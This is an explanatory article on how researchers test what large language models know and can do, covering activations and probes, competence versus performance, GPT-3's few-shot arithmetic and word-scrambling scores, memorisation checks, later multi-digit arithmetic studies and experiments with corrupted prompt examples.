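# What a Large Language Model Has Learned and What Prompting Can Show: Testing Representations and Abilities

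## How a language model produces an answer, and four claims about its abilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. After training on very large collections of text, such models can translate, write programs and do arithmetic, although nobody programmed these abilities individually. Researchers therefore have to find out after training what a model has learned. They can grade its answers to questions, or they can examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The two methods often give different results. A model may hold information that its answers never show, and it may answer correctly for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

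### From a question to a chosen token

When a user asks a language model "What is 48 plus 76?", a fixed program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a set vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, in which each vector has 12,288 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "76" contains no information about the 48 that came before it.

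The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) writes this for layer ℓ as

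h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The running sum h is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

Researchers partly know how the layers compute a sum. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) traces the steps through one model. A small set of attention heads (the units that do the copying), mostly in layers 9 to 14, brought the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combined them into a vector that stood for the sum, and the MLPs of layers 19 to 27, with a few more heads, turned that vector into scores for possible answers. So the model contains a vector that stands for 124 several layers before it produces any output. The paper also reports signs of the same method in two other models.

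After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an output matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose "124" has a logit of 9 and "114" a logit of 7. The difference of 2 makes "124" about 7.4 times as probable as "114" (e² ≈ 7.4), regardless of the other tokens' logits. A sampling program then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same model can answer 124 on one run and 114 on the next. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, so everything the model has written becomes part of its input.

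### What training fixes and what a prompt supplies

Training sets the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its layers. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in this way. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given "What is 48 plus 76?", it might well continue with "What is 31 plus 95?", because worksheets list such questions one after another.

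Developers usually train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. They often also use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), makers of reasoning models typically add training on worked solutions and on problems with checkable answers. It is an open question how much this training changes the information the model holds rather than just what it writes. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compares base and chat versions of several models on grammar and word meaning. Instruction training raised scores on prompted questions but did not significantly change the information researchers could read from the activations. This result covers language tasks and may not hold for arithmetic.

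A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model, and it does not change the model's weights. Brown and colleagues classified prompts by how many demonstrations, or solved examples, they contain. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. A few-shot prompt for the sum would list some solved additions and end with "48 plus 76" unsolved. Brown and colleagues reported three-digit arithmetic among the abilities they found with few-shot prompts. They chose these terms to avoid taking a position on whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training. Demonstrations also show what format the answer should take, and Brown and colleagues noted that a task without them can be "unfairly hard" even for a person.

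Terra Blevins argues in The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?* that almost all the knowledge behind a prompted answer must already be in the model, because the prompt contains so little. This makes prompting a way to test what knowledge is in the model's weights. A good answer is some evidence that the knowledge was there, but a bad one may only mean that the prompt was bad. In Blevins's example, slight changes to the prompt's wording drastically changed a model's translation of one French sentence. Researchers therefore use the term "elicitation" for any procedure meant to make a model show an ability it has, such as better prompts, several sampled answers, longer reasoning or further training.

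### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a similar problem with people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in practice. English grammar permits the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", but few listeners can follow it. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to limited memory. The same rules also produce easy phrases, but in this one listeners lose track of the unfinished clauses.

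Psychologists adopted the distinction between competence and performance to study creatures that cannot explain themselves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They may drop their toys because of poor motor control. A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim sign language in case only his vocal tract prevented him from speaking. He learned words and short phrases but no syntax. Firestone called for the same care in testing machines, mainly programs that classify images.

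Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction for language models without the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely behaviour meets some standard, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A model can perform well without competence, or badly despite having it. A model with a giant table of memorised sums would answer 48 plus 76 correctly but have no competence at addition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on false-belief tests, which check whether the test-taker can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A base model may be unable to reply in the format such a test demands, yet still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are much quicker to doubt that a success shows competence than to doubt that a failure shows a lack of it.

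The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the transfer. In a 2026 lecture, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, he holds that language models' errors are errors of competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reconstructs his reasoning from an earlier paper: the weights and the preceding text fully determine the next-word probabilities, and the model always computes them. More time can help a confused listener, who can go over the sentence again, but not the model.

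That last step no longer looks right. Reasoning models solve more hard problems when testers let them write for longer. Katzir could reply that the written steps are new input, not more time spent on the original input. But Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before it answers. One test sentence described somebody who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer. The weights and the text stayed the same throughout.

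So something like a performance limit does exist in these systems. What does not carry over is the clean line between the knowledge and the obstacle. A linguist can give reasons for treating memory as separate from grammar. In a language model the same weights do the sum and handle the format of the question, and there is no agreed account of what "ideal conditions" would be. Researchers accordingly put competence in different places:

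- *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* puts it in the probabilities that a model gives to whole sentences. Across six models, comparing the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" nearly always worked better than asking which was the better sentence, though all the prompts were zero-shot.
- *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* puts it in what researchers can read from the activations.
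- *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) ties it to the properties that causally determine performance, and remarks that no generally accepted framework for studying it in language models existed.

(Whether a language model could serve as a theory of *human* competence is a separate dispute. It turns, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), on controversial assumptions in linguistics, and one can test a model's abilities without settling it.)

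### Four claims about an ability

It is safer to drop the single word and say which claim is at stake. For a model and an ability X there are at least four:

1. Encoding: the model's activations contain information about X in a form that a researcher can decode. Such decodable information is a representation.
2. Use: the model relies on that information to produce some output.
3. Prompting: some prompt gets the model to do X, with the weights unchanged.
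4. Training: a limited amount of further training gets the model to do X.

None of these guarantees the others, as some invented cases show.

A model might answer small additions from a memorised table. A researcher could still train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to detect whether the units digits carry, as 8 and 6 do in 48 plus 76. If the researcher then altered the activations until the probe detected no carry, the model might still answer 124. In that case, the model encodes the carry but does not use it to produce the answer. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature from a network even when it contributes little to what the network does.

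Suppose a model chooses between "colour" and "color" from clues about the writer's country. When a researcher changes the country information in the model's activations, the spelling changes too. But the developers have trained the model to decline every question about where a writer comes from, and no prompt overcomes this training. The model uses the information to choose a spelling even though prompting can't make it name the country, so a claim that a model uses information should specify which output the information affects.

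Prompting can also produce a correct answer that the model did not encode beforehand. A model multiplies 347 by 689 correctly if the prompt asks for written steps, but its activations at the last token of the question don't encode the product. The model computes the product only as it writes the steps. A claim about encoding must therefore specify a token and layer.

A hypothetical base model whose pretraining text included thousands of chess games illustrates the training claim. Testers give it the moves of a game in an unusual notation and ask for the name of the opening, and every prompt fails. They then train it on fifty examples that cover ten openings, and afterwards it names eighty openings that were not in the examples. The examples cannot have supplied those names, so the limited training elicited an ability that prompting had not.

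The word "limited" matters in that claim. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that GPT-2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, reached 99.74% on held-out additions after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The examples came from a set of tens of thousands of questions, one for each pair of numbers up to 260. After so much training on addition, the score doesn't show whether the model already had the ability or acquired it during fine-tuning.

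Successes are also stronger evidence than failures. One prompt that works reliably on cases the model cannot have memorised establishes the prompting claim, but even after a hundred prompts fail, the next might work. Similarly, when a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

### Scoring by rank: AUC

Many of these tests give a number for each case, such as a probe's output or a margin between two answers. A common summary of such numbers is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a tester asks a model whether each of four sums is more than 100 and records the logit of YES minus the logit of NO:

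| Sum | Right answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 48 + 76 | YES | 3.1 |
| 65 + 39 | YES | 1.2 |
| 41 + 52 | NO | 1.9 |
| 20 + 13 | NO | 0.4 |

Every margin is above zero, so a model that picks the likelier answer says YES four times and gets half of them right, no better than a coin. The AUC takes no notice of where zero lies and compares each positive case with each negative one. The 3.1 beats both 1.9 and 0.4, while the 1.2 beats 0.4 and loses to 1.9. Three of the four comparisons come out right, so the AUC is 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (A tie counts as half.)

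The margins thus carry information about the size of the sum that the answers do not show. A cut-off at 1 instead of 0 would give three right answers out of four, but only a tester who already has the right answers could find that cut-off, and the model does not apply it. Four cases are also far too few for a real test, since swapping a single pair changes the AUC by 0.25.

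## Testing an ability with a prompt: the GPT-3 experiments

The prompting claim is the easiest of these to test, because the tester needs only text. Brown and colleagues tested it on a large scale in 2020, running GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing datasets and several tasks they had invented. They never fine-tuned the model, so any difference between its zero-shot and few-shot scores on a task had to come from the prompt. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but many of the arguments about what a prompted score can show began with these experiments and are easiest to follow using the original numbers.

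### How Brown and colleagues built and scored a prompt

For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew K solved examples at random from the task's training set, separated them with one or two line breaks, and put the question at the end without its answer. K was limited by GPT-3's context window, the 2,048 tokens that the model could take in at once. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where a dataset had separate questions for tuning, they tried a few values of K on those and used the best one on the test. The arithmetic prompts held 50 solved problems and the word-scrambling prompts held 100.

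The scoring depended on the kind of answer. In multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues computed the probability GPT-3 gave each option after the prompt, usually corrected for the option's length, and took the most probable option as its answer. On three datasets they got better results by dividing this probability by the option's probability after the word "Answer:" alone, which removes the advantage of common phrases. When a question had only two possible answers, they gave them meaningful names, such as True and False instead of 0 and 1. When GPT-3 had to write its answer, they used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers (here four) at every step. In arithmetic, only the exact number counted as correct.

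### The same weights at 34% and at 80%

For each kind of arithmetic they generated 2,000 random problems. These are some of GPT-3's scores, in per cent:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |

With few-shot prompts GPT-3 also solved every two-digit addition, 94.2% of three-digit subtractions and 9.3% of five-digit additions.

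On three-digit addition, GPT-3 solved 684 of 2,000 problems (34.2%) with the zero-shot prompt and 1,608 (80.4%) with fifty solved examples in the prompt. The 175 billion weights were the same in both cases, so there were at least 924 problems that GPT-3 got right with the examples and wrong without them. A tester who had run only the zero-shot prompt would have reported that GPT-3 fails at three-digit addition about two times in three. That would have been accurate for that prompt but would have understated what GPT-3 could do. The 46.2-point difference is an elicitation gap, the difference between a model's score under one procedure and its score under a stronger one. Even 80.4% may understate GPT-3's ability, because it is the best of only three settings and another prompt might have done better.

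GPT-3's success also depended on its weights. Given the same kind of few-shot prompts, the next smaller model, with 13 billion weights, solved only half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of the problems in every other kind of arithmetic. GPT-3 did significantly better with no examples than any smaller model did with them. Fifty solved sums were therefore of little use to a model whose weights lacked whatever GPT-3's weights contained. The scores don't show what that was. It could have been a finished ability to add, which the examples merely called up, or a more general ability to pick up a pattern from examples.

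### Scrambled words

Brown and colleagues designed their word-scrambling tasks to look for this second kind of ability. They took the 10,000 most frequent English words of a suitable length, distorted them in five ways and asked for the original word. The scores are again in per cent:

| Distortion | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
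| Scrambled, except the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Letters cycled round | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Scrambled, except the first and last letter | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The last row is surprising because a hundred examples did not help GPT-3 reverse words, a simple task that is surely easier for a person than solving an anagram. Tokenization may be part of the reason. GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 of a word, so the model usually receives a common word as one or two tokens rather than letter by letter, and it must have learned how those tokens are spelled to undo a distortion. But this obstacle affects all five tasks, and GPT-3 made some progress on the other four. Reversal may be harder because it leaves almost no letters in their usual place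 or order, while the other tasks leave at least some, though Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Had GPT-3 memorised the sums?

A correct answer to an addition problem shows little about a model's ability to add if the model copied it from its training text. Brown and colleagues therefore searched that text for their three-digit problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. Even if GPT-3 had memorized all 17 answers, excluding those problems would lower its addition score by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

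The search could have missed copies in other forms, such as sums in a table or in columns. But for memorised problems to account for even half of the 1,608 right answers, the search would have to have missed about 98% of the copies. Word-for-word memory of the problems is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole score.

Their other argument was based on GPT-3's mistakes. The model often failed to carry a 1, as in 48 + 76 = 114, and they took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. These errors are evidence against GPT-3 having memorised whole sums, but it could also have made them by memorising only single-digit sums and combining them incorrectly.

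Later work found that arithmetic performance depended on the training text in a way the search could not have detected. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-style models whose training text they could inspect. They reasoned that a model with proper arithmetic skills should multiply by 23 about as well as by 24, averaged over many second factors. But the models did better with numbers that were more common in the training text. The models may really calculate when the numbers are common, but a tester who uses mostly common numbers will overrate the ability.

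Copying is a greater risk with ready-made benchmarks than with random sums, because benchmark questions and answers are often on the web. Brown and colleagues tried to filter test questions out of the training text, but a bug caused the filter to miss some, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They later estimated how much the remaining overlap affected the scores, judged the effect minimal for most datasets, and withheld or marked the few scores it might have inflated.

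### Recognising a task or learning it

Brown and colleagues took no general position on whether GPT-3 learns tasks from its examples or recognises them, but they leaned towards learning for the scrambled words. GPT-3 could rarely do those tasks zero-shot, and such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, though they could not confirm this. The first reason is weak given what happened with addition, because a low zero-shot score may only mean that the instruction was a poor prompt.

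An early criticism came from nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked on language processing, in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He accepted that GPT-3 was really solving the sums, but asked what the fifty examples were for and what the fiftieth could add to the first forty-nine. He argued that if the model had learned arithmetic from its training text, it should need hardly any examples, since the plus sign in the prompt has its usual meaning. If it instead worked out the meaning of the plus sign from the examples, that would be an astonishing general reasoning ability, and the GPT-3 paper should have been about that. He also complained that the paper had dozens of graphs of scores against model size but only two of scores against the number of examples. In one of those two, for a set of language tasks called SuperGLUE, scores rose with the first example and then stayed almost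 flat.

Some readers of the post chose the second alternative, arguing that general reasoning was the simplest explanation because it would account for the sums, the verbal analogies and GPT-3's correct use of made-up words. nostalgebraist replied that analogies and new words are part of language, which everyone agreed GPT-3 was good at. Of the other results, therefore, only the scrambled words might be relevant. Another reader thought the improvement from zero-shot to few-shot was nearly conclusive, because the weights do not change and so the improvement must happen while the model is processing the prompt. That is true, but recognising a familiar task would also happen during that processing.

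He proposed inventing new arithmetics as a better test. If GPT-3 infers rules from examples, it should do roughly as well on an invented system as on the real one, and its score should depend more on how complicated the system is than on how closely it resembles ordinary arithmetic. One reader objected that many people would fail such a test too. This limits what a failure would show, but a success would still have been informative.

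Other replies looked ahead to future models and treated the trend as the most important result, because several tasks that the smaller models had failed at, including arithmetic, became feasible at 175 billion weights. nostalgebraist thought the same graphs were flat for many tasks. In a later post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, he attributed the enthusiasts' hopes for still larger models to GPT-3 already being smarter than GPT-2. This disagreement about the trend has no bearing on what the fifty examples do.

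Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, gave his first horn some evidence. They argued that examples mostly locate a task among those the model has already learned. Their test case was translation from French, which nobody could learn from ten pairs of phrases. They scored the translations with BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference version (higher is better). These are the results for the larger of their two models, a smaller relative of GPT-3:

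| Prompt | No example | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 format, run again | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| A sentence about a masterful French translator | 32.9 | not run | not run |

With the bare labels, adding ten examples raised the score by only a tenth of a point, and the prompt with no examples beat ten examples in the old format. A better-worded prompt could therefore supply most of what the examples had contributed in that format. Adding just one example lowered the score. Reynolds and McDonell found from the output that the model had treated the example as an earlier part of a story and carried its content over. Brown and colleagues had seen a similar dip on LAMBADA, where the model must guess the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no example, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several, enough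 to make it clear that the answer had to be exactly one word.

The evidence is weak support for the conclusion, though. Reynolds and McDonell tested only one task, for reasons of time and money, and their thesis is almost bound to be true for that task. They reported the same result on other benchmarks but gave no figures. On their smaller model, the bare labels with no examples scored 23.5, lower than the 25.1 that the old format scored with ten examples. None of their prompts reached the 38.3 that Brown and colleagues had reported for 64 examples on a model of supposedly the same size. They could not rerun that test, and three of their four reruns of the zero-shot and one-shot prompts scored lower than the published results.

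In the 2020 results, the first example accounted for 31 of the 46 points that examples added on three-digit addition. One solved sum cannot teach addition, so most of that gain must come from recognising the task or the form of the answer. On words with inserted symbols, the first example accounted for a similar share, 37 of 59 points, but there a single example can convey the entire rule, which is to delete the symbols. The cause of a gain therefore cannot be inferred from its size, and later experiments with altered examples were needed to separate learning a rule from recognising the task or answer format.

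### What a success shows and what a failure shows

GPT-3's early users soon found that it often failed at a task with one prompt and succeeded with another. On 17 July 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen posted on Twitter: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate text. He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

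One successful prompt is enough to show that a model can be prompted to do a task, but a failure shows only that the particular prompt didn't work. For example, GPT-3 scored near chance at comparing word senses, but one user reported raising the score considerably with a rewritten prompt.

It does not follow that failures are worthless. Suppose a tester starts with even odds that a model has some ability. A model that has it still fails on 40% of prompts, and a model that lacks it fails on all of them. (The figures are invented.) After one failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the ability as

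0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

An able model fails three independent prompts with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. After three such failures, the probability that the model has the ability is therefore 0.064 / 1.064, or about 0.06, and most people would stop looking for it.

This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that 30% of models with the ability have some obstacle that defeats every prompt of the kind the tester writes, and that the rest fail one prompt in seven. The failure rate for a single prompt is still 40%, but the probability of three failures in a row is about 0.30, and after them the tester's probability that the model has the ability is 0.23. A thousand more failures would barely lower that figure. The way GPT-3 splits words into tokens could be such an obstacle to reversing them, since it is the same whatever the instruction.

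Repeating one prompt can be even less informative. Users can set a "temperature" that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, so repeating a prompt that failed adds no evidence. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion, includes a warning that if the most probable answer is wrong, GPT-3 will return it every time at this setting, even where drawing several answers at random and ranking them would nearly always find the right one.

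When a prompt fails, it helps to vary whatever might be causing the failure: the wording, the format, the examples, the way of choosing tokens, or the room for written steps. Some of these attempts will fail as well. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* describes a "scratchpad" prompt that wrote out the steps of each addition. On first impression, it did no better than the plain prompts. Such a result is more useful than another rewording because it rules out a specific explanation for the failure.

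Successes can also mislead, because a model without the ability may still produce right answers. In the same invented example, an able model succeeds on 60% of prompts. If leaked answers or a shortcut let an unable model succeed on 30%, one success raises the probability of the ability only from 0.5 to 0.67. If the tester can reduce that 30% to 5%, the same success raises it to 0.92. The search for copied sums was meant to guard against such misleading successes, and new problems are better than published ones for the same reason.

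A success may also be too narrow to show an ability. To show that a model can reject nonsense, a tester must also show that it doesn't reject meaningful questions. GPT-3 would answer nonsense questions as if they made sense, until users found a prompt that made it reply "Yo be real" instead. It then seemed able to tell sense from nonsense. The computer scientist Ernest Davis tried a version of this prompt that also allowed the answer "I don't know". GPT-3 now sometimes said "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and "I don't know" to many easy ones. With the original prompt, which did not suggest "I don't know", it had answered those questions wrongly.

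### Multi-digit arithmetic since GPT-3

Short additions are no longer a useful test. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that four base models with no special training in arithmetic scored 98.5% to 100% on simple additions. The smallest has about 7 billion weights, a twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3.

Multiplication remains hard for small models that must answer immediately. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them a bare prompt of the form "x × y =" and allowed ten tokens for the answer. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the products of two-digit numbers right, compared with 19.8% for GPT-3 zero-shot and 29.2% with fifty examples, though the problem sets were not identical. For three-digit numbers, it got 2.6% right. Another model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave wrong answers that were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the correct parity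 in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% expected by chance. This is a stronger version of the argument from carrying errors because it includes a count and a baseline. The model evidently computes something about the product that exact-match scoring doesn't capture. The pattern was weaker or absent in the other four models.

The largest models have the same trouble with longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of equal length and give only the answer, with 100 random problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and erred mainly when it failed to use the code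 or miscopied the result. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures can't be used to judge the strongest models of late 2026.

In most of the errors, the model either shifted one number by a few places before adding or carried wrongly, by carrying when a column summed to 9 or failing to carry when one summed to 10. These two kinds of error account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Bie and colleagues found that the carrying errors are roughly independent. If a model has probability p of making one at each borderline column, where the sum is 9 or 10, it gets n such columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are borderline. If p were 2%, for example, a model would make no carrying errors in 92% of 20-digit sums and 74% of 75-digit ones. Scores can therefore fall on longer sums even if the method is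 equally reliable at every column, so a falling score does not show that the model can add only short numbers.

Tokenization probably also explains GPT-5's shifting errors. Its tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and the model did better on numbers whose length is divisible by three, which leave no shorter group at the end. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that was significantly better. They think it is fair to demand that an intelligent system not depend on the form of the question, and that is a reasonable standard for a product. But when the aim is to test what the model can do at all, a prompt that asks for only the answer leaves out the most effective help.

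Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, measured how much that help improves accuracy. They tested eight leading models on calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, many of them with decimals. One of their scores is, roughly, the share of an answer's digits that come before the first error. Models that wrote little or no reasoning did very well on addition. On multiplication and division, no model without reasoning scored above 60%. Results improved only when the models could write at great length, and those that solved the difficult tasks wrote 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, and the reasoning they could read looked like work by hand. They could not be sure that a commercial model had followed this instruction, so they treat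 its scores as an upper bound.

Prompting a model to write out more steps does not always improve its accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) compares three prompts for adding long numbers, with built-in reasoning switched off in the models that had it. On 35-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B scored 26% when asked directly, 14% when asked to work step by step, and 39% when the prompt described addition as a procedure repeated for each column. For the other models, the procedure prompt did worse than the better of the two simpler prompts at every length but one.

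## What the examples in a prompt contribute

Adding fifty solved sums to the prompt more than doubled GPT-3's score on three-digit addition, but the scores could not show whether GPT-3 had learned from the sums or only recognised the task. Researchers have since tried to distinguish these explanations by corrupting the examples in controlled ways and measuring how much of the gain remains. They mostly use classification tasks, where they can make a label wrong without changing the rest of the prompt.

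Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the two possibilities task learning and task recognition. In task learning, the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to answers out of the examples. In task recognition, it works out which familiar task the examples belong to and then relies on what it learned in training. A model that only recognises tasks satisfies

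p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

The left side is the probability the model assigns to the answer y for a test input x when the prompt contains examples that pair each input with a label. The right side is the probability it assigns to y when the prompt gives the same inputs and labels as two separate lists. If the two sides are equal, the probability doesn't depend on which label is paired with which input.

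### One prompt with four sets of labels

Suppose a prompt contains four short film reviews, each followed by a label, and ends with "I loved every minute" for the model to label. A tester can keep the reviews and change only the labels:

| Review | Correct | Random | Flipped | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | positive | negative | negative | 7 |
| Two hours I want back. | negative | negative | positive | 3 |
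| The cast is superb. | positive | positive | negative | 7 |
| Dull from start to finish. | negative | positive | positive | 3 |

The correct, random and flipped columns each contain two positive and two negative labels. By the equation above, a model that only recognises the task should label the last review "positive" in all three cases, because each prompt contains film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative". With arbitrary labels, this model cannot tell whether to answer 3 or 7. A model that only learns from the examples should answer "positive" after correct labels, guess after random ones, and answer "negative" after flipped ones and 7 after arbitrary ones.

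Over many test reviews, half of them positive, these predictions become accuracies. Say that either kind of model gets 90% right when nothing stands in its way. (The figure is invented.) The arbitrary column counts an answer as right if it fits the mapping in the prompt, and the others count the true sentiment:

| Model | Correct | Random | Flipped | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only recognises | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
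| Only learns | 90 | 50 | 10 | 90 |

A real model may follow the examples' mapping on a share w of the questions and its training on the rest. Random labels would then lower its accuracy by 40w points, and flipped labels would lower it by 80w. If w is 0.1, the drop under random labels is only 4 points, which a tester could easily mistake for noise.

### How little random labels hurt

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compared correct and random labels in prompt examples. They used six language models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3, and scored each in two ways, which they count as 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the input. The channel method picks the label after which the input is most probable. Their 26 datasets included sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases and multiple-choice questions.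 Each prompt held 16 examples, and they repeated most tests with five random draws of examples. For GPT-3 and the largest of the other models, they had the resources for only six datasets and three draws.

Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models still scored much higher with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

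Some of the models' scores could not have fallen much, though, because with the direct method, three of the smaller models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels. Some drops were also much larger than the average. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases.

On a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are correct by chance. Min and colleagues therefore also tried prompts in which every label was wrong, using nine of the datasets. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large further trained on few-shot prompts, kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10%, which was still better than its score with no examples.

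Most of the benefit therefore came from something other than the pairing of inputs and labels, so Min and colleagues changed the other features of the examples one at a time to find it. When they replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated text collection, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models scored by the direct method lost 5 to 16 points. Models scored by the channel method lost at most 2, probably because that method never requires them to produce a label.

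The format was just as important. Prompts that listed only the inputs, or only the labels, did about as badly as prompts with no examples, and sometimes worse. But when the prompt paired random sentences with random labels from the right set, and so contained only the task's labels and format, MetaICL with the direct method kept 95% of the benefit in classification.

Scores also rose little beyond about eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random. This fits the other results, since a few examples are enough to show what the inputs look like, which labels are allowed and where the answer goes.

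Min and colleagues concluded that these models did not learn new tasks from a prompt in the strict sense of picking up the mapping from the examples. The models did learn in a looser sense, because they adapted to the text, the labels and the format and became more accurate. Random labels cannot teach a model which reviews are favourable, so a model that classifies well after seeing them must already have had that information in its weights. A tester who has only unlabelled reviews can therefore get close to a few-shot score by labelling them at random.

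### Instructions that describe the wrong task

A prompt usually contains an instruction as well as examples. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) asked whether the instruction's meaning matters. They wrote more than 30 templates for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Good templates used a question like "Can we infer that...?" Misleading ones used a question about whether the second sentence was a paraphrase of the first, or whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant ones had a remark about boiling bonito flakes between the two sentences, and a last group had no added text. The answer was always "yes" or "no".

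Webson and Pavlick found no practical difference between good, misleading and irrelevant templates for GPT-3 with 16 examples in the prompt. GPT-3 did worse only with templates that added no text, scoring below 50%. Webson and Pavlick trained the other, smaller models on the examples instead of putting the examples in the prompt. These models also learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from good ones, but each did significantly better with good templates than with at least one of the two misleading kinds.

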